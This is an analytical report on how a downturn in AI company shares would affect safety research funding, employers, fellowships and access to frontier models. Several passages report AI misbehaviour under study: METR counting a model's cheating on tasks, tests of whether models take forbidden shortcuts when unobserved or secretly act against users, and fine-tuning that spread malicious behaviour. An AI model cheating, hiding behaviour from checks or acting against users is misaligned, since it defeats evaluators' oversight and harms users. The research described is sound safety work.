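The nearest precedent for a sudden loss of safety funding is the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched it in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety as one of its main areas. The fund planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year. By the end of June it had made about $132 million in grants and investments.

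FTX could not repay its customers, and on 10 November the fund's whole staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

Before the collapse, some grantees had hired staff or left jobs expecting money that never arrived. Others had been paid but feared losing the money, because the managers of a bankrupt American company can try to recover payments it made before it failed. Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted several effective altruism projects, eventually agreed to return about $27 million. The Alignment Research Center, a safety group, said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

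Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding. But it paused most new grants of this kind for a time and became more selective, because it now had to support much of the field alone and the fortune behind it had shrunk.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving rose from about $18 million in 2022 to about $42 million in 2023, based on the rounds listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million that another group, Lightspeed Grants, organised with Tallinn's money. The fund doesn't give FTX as the reason, so the increase may have been a coincidence. Even so, it is the closest that recent safety funding has come to counter-cyclical giving. The extra $24 million was less than a fifth of what the Future Fund had given or promised by June 2022.

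Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $24 million through its main and hardware rounds in 2024 and expected to distribute $34.9 million in 2025, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). It estimates $20 million to $40 million for 2026, so its giving may not keep growing. Coefficient's grantees could not count on it to fill a gap of hundreds of millions of dollars.

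A fall in AI shares would be less severe than FTX's failure in some ways. Donors whose shares had halved could still give half as much, and no court would demand old grants back. But the sums are much larger now. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Many safety groups have evidently found this hard to do. The Coefficient grantmaker quoted above says that grantees are looking for other funders, but that money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's.

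### Government money and the move to "security"

Public funders could keep paying when share prices fall, because their money comes from taxes and borrowing. Britain set up what became its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

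In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to focus on security, including "demonstrable" risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to test foreign rivals' AI systems. It also told the centre to resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

The change resembles the demand for mission relevance that DARPA's researchers faced after the Mansfield Amendment. A group that tests whether a model can help someone attack a power grid can easily justify its work to a security ministry, but one that studies whether a future model might hide its aims has to explain why this matters to national security before anything has gone wrong. Some groups will reword their proposals, as DARPA's researchers did, and others will change what they study.

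So far the British institute has continued to fund the second kind of work. In July 2025, five months after the change of name, it launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The project's partners included Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and CIFAR, which had once supported neural network research. The government's spending review in June 2025 also set aside £240 million for the institute over several years. Another British agency, ARIA, has committed £59 million to a programme on mathematical safety guarantees.

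The American institute has always had much less money. Congress gave it $10 million for 2024. Coefficient recently granted at least that much to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to interest other mathematicians in AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after first talking to him. Governments can't approve money that quickly, but a slow budget process can also protect an institute's funding from a bad month on the stock market.

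Berger told Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping their staff. One of the best-known British cases is Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's former chief scientist, who now leads a new research organisation called Resolution. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. A government replacing such grants in an AI slump might have to find the money during a recession, and would probably expect more say over the research.

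### What funders could do before a slump

The cheapest way to protect grantees is to pay grants early. Future Fund grantees found out that a promised grant depends on the donor staying solvent, whereas money already paid is safe unless a court takes it back. A three-year grant protects a group much less than its total suggests if the funder pays it in yearly instalments and can cancel it.

Reserves can last much longer when income falls than when it stops. A group that raises and spends $10 million a year and holds $15 million in reserve could operate for 18 months with no new income. If its income fell by 40 per cent, it would lose $4 million a year, and the reserve would cover the gap for almost four years without any cuts. Funders often dislike paying for reserves because the money seems idle. But in biomedical research, even short gaps in funding drove junior people out of laboratories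 that depended on one grant, so reserves can be very valuable.

Donors can hold reserves too. The donor with $10 billion could sell $1.5 billion of AI shares and hold the proceeds in cash or short-term government bonds, enough for three years of grants at $500 million a year. If AI shares then doubled, the donor would make a small sacrifice, ending up with $16.5 billion instead of $18 billion. If they halved, the reserve would still cover the grants. The donor would keep most of the hedge while removing most of the risk it poses to salaries.

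Coefficient may have such a reserve by accident, though the money would help in a crash only if it isn't still in AI shares. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a grantmaker seeking applicants wrote that if Coefficient hired one person fewer, millions of dollars would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter was puzzled because he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some of them might be waiting for a review, looking for other donors, or able to do useful work with the money but not enough to justify a grant.

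An endowment would give the most security, but it is expensive. A research institute that spends $50 million a year and draws 4 per cent of its endowment annually would need $1.25 billion, more than Coefficient's AI safety budget for 2026. The same sum would pay for $250 million of research a year for five years. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient's staff think it may, most of the endowment would still be unspent when the research mattered most. Endowing a few posts or one small institute makes more sense than endowing the whole field.

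Coefficient Giving has chosen to spend quickly. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years, and that growing now will prepare them for the new AI donors. It has encouraged grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient admits that it doesn't know how much new money will come, or when. If the new donors are late, these groups will have high costs and no one to take over from Coefficient, much like Symbolics, the Lisp machine maker that signed ten-year leases just before its sales collapsed. A separate promise to cover the costs of shrinking slowly would reduce the risk to staff.

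Some popular funding arrangements, such as matching pledges, would make a slump worse. Since 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered pledges under which it might give $2 for every $1 that a group raises elsewhere. A group that raises $1 million then receives $3 million in total. If its other donations halve, so does the match, and it receives only $1.5 million. The fund could offset this by promising in advance to match more generously after a fall in other funding, say $5 for every $1. The group would then still receive $3 million, but the fund would have to give $2.5 million instead of $2 million.

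## Which institutions would keep safety researchers employed and in contact?

Universities protect professors better than any other employer, but they offer much less job security to the students and short-contract researchers who do a lot of the work. Independent institutes have more freedom, though some could run out of money within a year of losing their main donor. AI companies pay well and have the best models, but they can close a safety team with little notice. Government bodies are steadier, although ministers can redirect their research. Keeping people in contact costs far less than employing them, so workshops and online forums could probably outlast many of the jobs.

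### Four kinds of employer

These are typical arrangements, and there are many exceptions.

| Home | Who pays salaries | How fast posts can go | What staff are rewarded for | Freedom to publish unwelcome results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Fees and public money for professors; grants for most others | Slowly for permanent staff; when a grant or contract ends for others | Papers, citations and teaching | High |
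| Independent institute | Donors, sometimes customers | Weeks or months | Work that donors and users value | High, unless it needs a company's models or contracts |
| AI company | Customers and investors | Days | Usefulness to the company | The company decides |
| Government body | Taxpayers | Often at the next budget | Usefulness to ministers and officials | Varies, and some findings stay secret |

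Tenure is a permanent post that an American university can normally end only for serious misconduct or in a severe financial crisis. British universities stopped granting it to new academics in the late 1980s, so they can make even permanent staff redundant.

Company staff often receive part of their pay in shares, so in a market crash they could lose their jobs and much of their savings at the same time. Few could then afford to spend six months looking for another safety job.

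### Two Scottish institutes founded in 1983

The Turing Institute in Glasgow (unrelated to today's Alan Turing Institute in London) tried to support AI research outside a university. Donald Michie founded it with two colleagues, nine years after Edinburgh split up his department. An archivist's note, *Leaflet about Turing Institute* (Pike, 2012), describes it as a not-for-profit company whose researchers worked closely with departments of the University of Strathclyde.

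By 1986 the institute had 25 people, 12 of them researchers, according to ESN (1986), a bulletin of the US Office of Naval Research. Its customers included the Navy, which wanted a program to assign people to jobs under its eligibility rules, and the American company Westinghouse, which paid for basic research on how two robots might interact. Britain's Alvey Programme and Europe's ESPRIT supplied other projects. Companies subscribed to the institute's library, which had a database of about 20,000 items, and firms such as Rolls-Royce sent employees for three to six months of training and research.

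Having so many customers didn't protect the institute for long, perhaps because many of them wanted AI for similar reasons. Westinghouse's three-year contract was due to end around the start of 1988 and the Navy's that autumn. Alvey also ended in 1988. The institute won other work, including projects for Sun Microsystems, but it was in financial trouble from 1989. In 1992 Scottish Enterprise, a public development agency, took a £250,000 shareholding. If 25 people cost £40,000 each a year, which is only a guess, that money would have paid them for three months.

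The directors eventually called in a liquidator. According to a minister's account in Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, Scottish Enterprise had known about the difficulties for around six months and had made clear that it had done everything it could for the institute in its existing form.

Edinburgh founded a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute, in the same year as the Turing Institute, but kept it inside the university. It worked alongside the academic AI department to encourage people to use AI methods. In 1998, as Williams recounts, the university combined the institute and the department with the computer science department and two research centres to form what is now the School of Informatics, which has about 370 academic staff.

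A university can merge a struggling group into a healthier one, and students kept coming to Edinburgh regardless of what companies thought of expert systems. The Turing Institute had no parent organisation that could arrange such a merger. Two cases can't prove much, though, and Edinburgh was also the stronger centre. The closure didn't end people's careers either. Arthur van Hoff, for example, had left for Sun in 1992 and wrote the compiler for the first version of Java.

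### How Oxford closed an institute that had money

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University had the opposite problem, because it had money it could not spend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of extinction. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its first researchers, describes early years when Bostrom had only three paid researchers, who sometimes did less relevant work to pay the bills. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) attracted more donors. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff.

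But FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, getting the money into FHI's account took 308 emails. In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising, and a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

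People disagree about who was to blame for FHI's closure. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes a statement from Oxford that it had considered the best structures for its research and recognised FHI's important contribution. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Former staff believed that the faculty had set out to stifle their work. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 in a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics.

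A scandal then made FHI's position worse. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to release a racist email he had written in 1996, and he published it himself with an apology. The university suspended and investigated him, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. The hiring freeze had begun about two years before the email came out, so the email can't have started the decline.

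The faculty and FHI also judged research differently. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI was also an odd fit for a philosophy faculty because it had grown larger than the faculty itself and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

FHI's largest team, the Governance of AI Program, left Oxford in 2021, before FHI closed, to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Sandberg says has had great success. Other staff discussed leaving or moving to the physics faculty, but they valued their connection with Oxford. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

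Ough contrasts FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional institute that had managed to work with the same university faculty. That institute also closed, at the end of July 2025. Its website lists dozens of papers in respected journals but gives no reason for the closure. Open Philanthropy had contributed £2,395,000 to its running costs. Academic respectability and a rich donor were evidently not enough to keep it open.

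### A safety centre among computer scientists

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, has operated since 2016, and it also depends on gifts. In one grant, Open Philanthropy committed $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. But CHAI sits within the Berkeley AI Research Lab (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*), so the researchers around it work on closely related subjects and judge research in similar ways.

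CHAI also has members with ordinary university posts. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page lists Emma Pierson, an assistant professor of computer science who takes her own doctoral students. If the gifts stopped, professors like her would still have salaries and classes to teach, but CHAI's administrators and postdoctoral researchers might lose their jobs.

An assistant professor in the United States usually has about six years to earn tenure, mainly by publishing work that other academics respect. Safety researchers would find that much harder if their field went out of fashion, as neural network researchers did when reviewers kept rejecting their papers.

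### How long could an independent institute last?

METR, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and LawZero are not part of a university or an AI company. FAR.AI does technical research and runs workshops. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in 2025, with about $30 million from donors, to develop safer kinds of AI. Redwood's new grant is more than twice that amount, but it all comes from a single funder, Coefficient Giving. American charities' tax returns usually appear long after the year they cover, so outsiders can seldom tell how much money such a group now has in reserve.

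These institutes are fairly free to publish, but those that test companies' models need the companies' cooperation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and METR released a detailed report in late August. A company that disliked such a report could choose a different investigator next time.

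Runway is how long an organisation can operate before its reserves run out. It equals the reserves divided by the gap between annual spending and remaining income. Suppose an institute spends $12 million a year, with $4 million going to fixed costs such as rent, administration and a computing contract, and $8 million to 32 researchers at $250,000 each. One donor gives $9 million a year, others give $3 million, and the institute has $6 million in reserve. If the main donor stops, the gap is $9 million a year and the reserve lasts eight months.

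If the director dismisses half the researchers at once, the gap falls to $5 million and the money lasts a little over 14 months. If the director waits six months in case the donor returns, the institute uses up $4.5 million first. The same dismissals then keep it open for less than four more months, so it closes in under ten months. Redundancy pay would shorten these periods. But a director who acts at once and finds a new donor in the seventh month will have lost 16 trained people unnecessarily.

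The worst problem in this example is that fixed costs exceed the remaining $3 million of income, so the institute would eventually close even if it dismissed every researcher. If fixed costs were $1 million, the same income would support eight researchers for as long as it lasted. An institute with one main donor would be much safer if its other income covered its fixed costs. Short leases and computing rented by the month would help, though they often cost more in good times.

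### Company safety teams

Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI, went on to lead OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said that spreading the work across its research groups would help it meet its safety goals, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that it had much more to do. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, later that month. OpenAI was growing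 fast at the time, so company researchers can lose their team even without a downturn.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups about the dismissals and their concerns about AI. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said the company told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI disputed the researchers' account, saying an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking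 out".

OpenAI's statement was too vague for outsiders to tell which account was right. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, some of which could be dangerous if leaked. But it also decides what counts as a secret, investigates suspected breaches and controls access to the models. According to ABC News, the three feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety. If so, the effect on their remaining colleagues could be greater than the effect of losing three people.

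### Government bodies

A government institute with a budget for several years, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is well protected from a stock market crash but less protected from a minister with different priorities.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national body for AI, is formally a charity but relies heavily on public money. In October 2025 it launched a programme focused mainly on defence, national security, health and the environment (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*). This followed a reorganisation, a series of resignations and a call for change from Peter Kyle, then the science secretary. The institute also appointed a former air force officer to review its defence work. Researchers working on the favoured subjects may now be more secure, but others may have to change subject or leave.

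Government researchers can also have trouble publishing. Officials may keep a finding secret because it would help attackers, or because a company let them test an unreleased model in confidence. Both can be good reasons, but the public learns less.

### Who would lose their jobs first?

Most of the protection universities offer goes to permanent staff. In the studies of delayed biomedical grants, the people who lost jobs were students and postdoctoral researchers, not faculty. Many foreign researchers also need a job to keep their visas.

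Nearly everyone at FHI was in the exposed group. It hired people on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that about 30 per cent had their first contract extended. He defends this policy, arguing that Oxford could hardly dismiss anyone, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people who might not work out.

The policy also meant that a hiring freeze could empty the institute without any dismissals. Suppose 30 people hold two-year contracts with evenly spaced end dates. If the institute can't renew contracts or hire replacements, 15 people remain after one year and none after two. The freeze at FHI eased at times, so the decline was slower, but by June 2022 headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Lewis Hammond, who had joined in 2019, learned that FHI was closing when a university technician told him to return his computer.

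Safety funders could cheaply support many junior people while they looked for new posts. Paying 50 of them $5,000 a month for six months would cost $1.5 million, about 0.15 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026. This would help most in a short slump. In a long one, the recipients would also need jobs to move into.

### Fellowships

Fellowships bring new people into safety research and introduce them to established researchers. MATS, one of the best known, started in 2021 and pairs each newcomer with a mentor for about three months, mostly in Berkeley or London. Donors pay for most of it, and Open Philanthropy is among the largest. At a guessed $40,000 per place for stipend, housing, computing and staff time, 100 places would cost $4 million.

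A fellowship could run on much less money if people took part from home and mentors volunteered their time. SPAR, another mentoring programme, already works remotely and part-time. But without a stipend, only people with savings or another job could afford to give it much time. Participants would also miss the chance meetings in an office that often lead to work.

A slump would also leave fewer safety jobs for fellows to move into. The Global Priorities Institute instead prepared young economists to move to established universities. It lists 14 placements from its predoctoral programme, including at MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics. Researchers who follow that route no longer depend on safety donors for a salary, although their new departments may steer them towards other subjects.

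### Workshops, forums and conferences

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) planned to invite about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop in 2026 (CHAI, 2026). Participants may repeat what they hear but not say who said it, which makes it easier for company staff to speak frankly. If travel, rooms and food cost $1,500 per person, which is a guess, a meeting of that size would cost $375,000, whether the host or the participants' employers pay. Using student rooms and having fewer people take long flights might halve that. A smaller meeting can also do a lot of good, as the neural network researchers' workshops at Snowbird show.

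Researchers in some small fields need to meet only occasionally. In 2007 FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a human mind onto a computer, and published a research plan the next year. A workshop in Oxford in 2023 brought together many of the same people and some new ones. Sandberg, who helped write the plan, says the field had stayed small but grown steadily. AI safety changes too fast for researchers to wait 16 years between meetings, but a shared research plan is a cheap way for scattered people to keep working on the same problems.

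Online forums are cheaper still for those who use them. In November 2006 FHI helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, which led to LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers still post their work. FHI has since closed, but a charity, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong, mostly on donations. Running a basic version of a busy forum might cost several hundred thousand dollars a year, because it needs programmers and moderators as well as servers. A mailing list, like the one that connected neural network researchers in the late 1980s, costs almost nothing.

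However, university hiring committees may give little credit for forum posts, and company employees often can't write about their most important results. Papers at academic conferences count for more. FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly because AI specialists doubted that safety was a real science, and Sandberg thinks these papers helped make the field credible.

Conferences also cost safety funders little, since universities and companies already pay for most people's travel. A safety workshop can be held just before or after a larger conference, when many of the people it wants to attract are already in town. In December 2012, FHI followed an Oxford conference on artificial general intelligence with one on the technology's effects. In a slump, though, employers would probably cut travel early. Attendance at AI conferences fell for more than a decade after 1986.

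Shared offices are the most expensive way to keep people in touch, but people who share one see each other every day. FHI spent its last years in Trajan House, an Oxford building designed to get people from several organisations to mix over lunch. After FHI closed, the university wouldn't let the other organisations use FHI's empty rooms.

### The case for a mixture

The four kinds of employer are vulnerable to different shocks, so the field would be safer with researchers at all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers, all at AI companies, and a crash leads the companies to lay off half of them. The field loses 500 people unless other employers hire them. If the 1,000 had been spread evenly across the four kinds of employer, and only the companies laid off half their researchers, the field would lose 125. But independent institutes often depend on donors who hold AI shares. If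 the institutes also laid off half their researchers, the loss would be 250.

Spreading researchers across institutions also gives them other places to work. More of the British AI researchers Fleck traced had changed centres than had stayed, and Leike moved from a university institute to a company and then to its rival. But someone who moves from a company to a university may have to leave data, code and models behind. Employers could agree in advance which methods their staff may publish or take with them, which would be much easier to negotiate during a boom than after a dismissal.

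A mixture of institutions also has drawbacks. Every small institute needs its own managers and accountants, groups that can't share secrets repeat each other's work, and some experiments need more computing power than a university can afford. The mixture also wouldn't stay balanced, because companies pay much more in good years and attract people away from universities and governments. This leaves the field most dependent on companies just before a crash.

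Universities already offer a partial answer by letting professors take leave for a year or two to work elsewhere. A safety researcher on leave could learn how a company trains its models without giving up a permanent post. But the arrangement helps only people who already have such a post, and a slump in university budgets would make new posts hard to find.

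## What happens to safety research that needs large models when money runs short?

Safety research on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, would probably suffer most in a slump, because outsiders depend on developers for access and often for free computing. Theory, governance and experiments on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would be easier to continue, and cheaper processors might even help. But results from small models don't always hold for frontier models, so cheap experiments can replace only some of the tests that researchers now run on them.

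### Four kinds of work

Theory and governance research mostly needs people and time. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) draws on company reports, standards, earlier research and conversations with experts to work out how much access outside testers need. Such work costs little beyond salaries, although it would be harder if companies published less.

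Experiments on small or open-weight models need a moderate amount of computing. In 2025, researchers on Anthropic's fellowship programme studied "subliminal learning". A "teacher" model with a preference for owls produced lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, according to a job advertisement reposted by Gravityer. Bad behaviour could spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. Each fellow now gets about $15,000 a month for computing (Almeida, 2026, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*). Over four months that is $60,000, nearly as much as the fellow's stipend for the same period, at $3,850 a week.

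Evaluating a frontier model requires access as well as money. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let it see the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before answering) and answered questions about its internal systems. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says these terms did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information.

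METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. A tester who saw only the final answers might have missed some of the cheating and greatly overrated the model.

Only a large developer can study how frontier-scale training produces a particular behaviour, unless it lets outsiders in. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Late that year Apollo Research, an independent safety group, was working on a four-month pilot inside OpenAI to test whether models could secretly act against users and whether safeguards would detect it. OpenAI said it would provide models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing. EconoTimes'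 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a complaint from Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

### Levels of access

Researchers often use the term "black-box access" for the use of a model through its ordinary interface. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers or the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on the researcher's own data). White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and other company records.

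| Access | What it allows | Who grants it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Sending prompts and reading answers | The developer, to most customers | A higher price, a closed account, a retired model or a government order |
| Fine-tuning | Training a model further | The developer, for selected models | The developer stops offering it |
| Weights | Examining and changing any part of a model | The developer, usually by publishing them | Downloaded copies remain, but new releases may stop |
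| Internal records | Checking how a company trained and monitored a model | The developer, by contract | The contract ends, or the company withholds records |

Deeper access to a model can make a test much cheaper. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a one-word answer that would reveal a dangerous tendency. A tester who asks the question 10,000 times still has about a 37 per cent chance of never seeing that answer. If the interface also reports the probability of each possible next word, the tester can get the answer's probability from a single query.

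Outside testers also need enough time with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that a European code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers got only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. In a week, testers can use their existing tools to find obvious problems, but they can seldom design a new test or repeat one that went wrong.

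Companies have sometimes agreed to more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and much unpublished information, and none had the right to approve the final report. But any of them could redact its own information or withdraw without the public finding out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were hard to defend and not especially relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. In a slump, a company that wanted to save money or avoid embarrassment could easily withdraw unnoticed.

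### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, notes that it was a general-purpose model, so it mattered for safety well beyond security. But the first 50 or so partners got access to find flaws in their own software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, many of them suppliers to critical industries such as power, water and healthcare. It named safety testers among the groups that would get priority later.

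That June, the United States restricted access further, using export controls to block two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), it let Anthropic resume supplying some "trusted" American firms.

In September Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar American organisations did. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Later that month *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute did. They dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course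 on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access.

None of these restrictions came from a shortage of money. The British institute had a budget for several years and still didn't get access to one model because of decisions made in America. Donors therefore can't protect frontier evaluation with grants alone.

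### What the free programmes offer

The companies' standing offers to outside researchers are much more modest than METR's arrangements. OpenAI gives successful applicants up to $1,000 in credits, which work only on its public models and expire after a year. According to OpenAI's help pages, researchers who change institutions can't take the credits with them and have to apply again. That could be a nuisance in a slump, when many people would be changing jobs.

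Anthropic has also offered free credits for safety and alignment research, but not access to unreleased models. Separately, it let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR analyse about 250,000 conversations with Claude through a tool that protected users' privacy. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, dangerous information, company secrets and accuracy, but had no other control over the content. Outsiders could not have collected that data themselves, even with unlimited money.

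### What one experiment costs

To compare costs, suppose researchers run a simple test of how often a model takes a forbidden shortcut. They write 200 tasks, give the model each one with and without signs that somebody is checking, and repeat each version 25 times, for a total of 10,000 runs. If each run uses 20,000 input tokens (words or pieces of words) and 4,000 output tokens, the test needs 200 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens.

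According to Gaugr, Anthropic's price for Mythos-class models, after an initial period of free credits, was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, a project that used 200 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens would spend $5,000 on each, or $10,000 in total. The same usage would cost $1,000 on a model at a tenth of the price.

The alternative is to run an open-weight model on rented chips. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for about $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39. A machine with eight of them, enough for many large open-weight models, would cost about $27 an hour. If it produced 1,000 output tokens a second across many simultaneous runs, the test would take 11 hours and cost about $300. The speed is a guess, and a very large model might be several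 times slower.

Researchers also need time to install the model and fix mistakes, so they might rent the machine for a week. That would cost about $4,600 at the median price, or about $8,000 at Amazon's rate for reserved machines, which IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists as $5.97 per processor per hour.

| Method | One test | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a machine rented for a week | $4,600 | $4,600 |
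| Interface at a tenth of the Mythos price | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Interface at the Mythos price | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The cheaper interface costs less than the rented machine for up to four tests, and more from the fifth test onwards. Salaries can matter more than the price of either. A researcher who costs $250,000 a year costs about $4,800 a week, so a week spent getting an open-weight model to work costs as much in pay as in processors.

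### Cheaper processors, fewer favours

A small group of ten researchers who each used $15,000 of free computing a month would need $1.8 million a year to replace it, enough to pay about seven salaries of $250,000. METR gets model access and tokens from several AI companies and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An AI company short of money might well start charging for them.

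Partnerships also take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to wider access, because somebody at the company has to set up secure systems, answer questions and check reports for secrets. They suggest saving time by appointing one person to deal with testers. A company cutting jobs might see that person as easier to lose than an engineer working on a product.

Developers could also publish fewer open-weight models. A company that has given models away to attract customers may need to charge for them, though one that has fallen behind might publish more to undercut its rivals. If open-weight releases stopped while frontier models kept improving, a one-year gap between the two would become a three-year gap after two years. Researchers could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but they would learn less and less from them about the newest ones.

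Processors would probably get cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that during the boom the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that machines for rent without a contract had sold out. If a crash forced AI companies to give up their contracts, safety researchers could rent machines that are unavailable to them now, and at lower prices. A group whose computing budget fell by 40 per cent while prices halved could buy 20 per cent more computing than before.

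Low chip rental prices might not last. When Nvidia's newer B200 came out in September 2025, it cost noticeably more to rent than the H200. The difference shrank to $0.28 an hour by November as supply surged, but has since widened to $1.80, according to the investor Tunguz. AI processors also have more uses than Lisp machines did, so other buyers would compete for them. Groups with cash in reserve would be best placed to take advantage of a short glut.

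A slump would therefore affect the four kinds of work very differently. Researchers working on open-weight models might do better than before if they kept their salaries. Those evaluating frontier models would gain little from cheap processors, because they can't run closed models on their own machines.

### Do results from small models carry over?

Losing access to frontier models would matter much less if findings from small models always held for large ones. Some effects do appear in models of very different sizes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers soon produced the same effect in open-weight models with about half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They could then look inside those models for the cause, which they couldn't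 do with GPT-4o.

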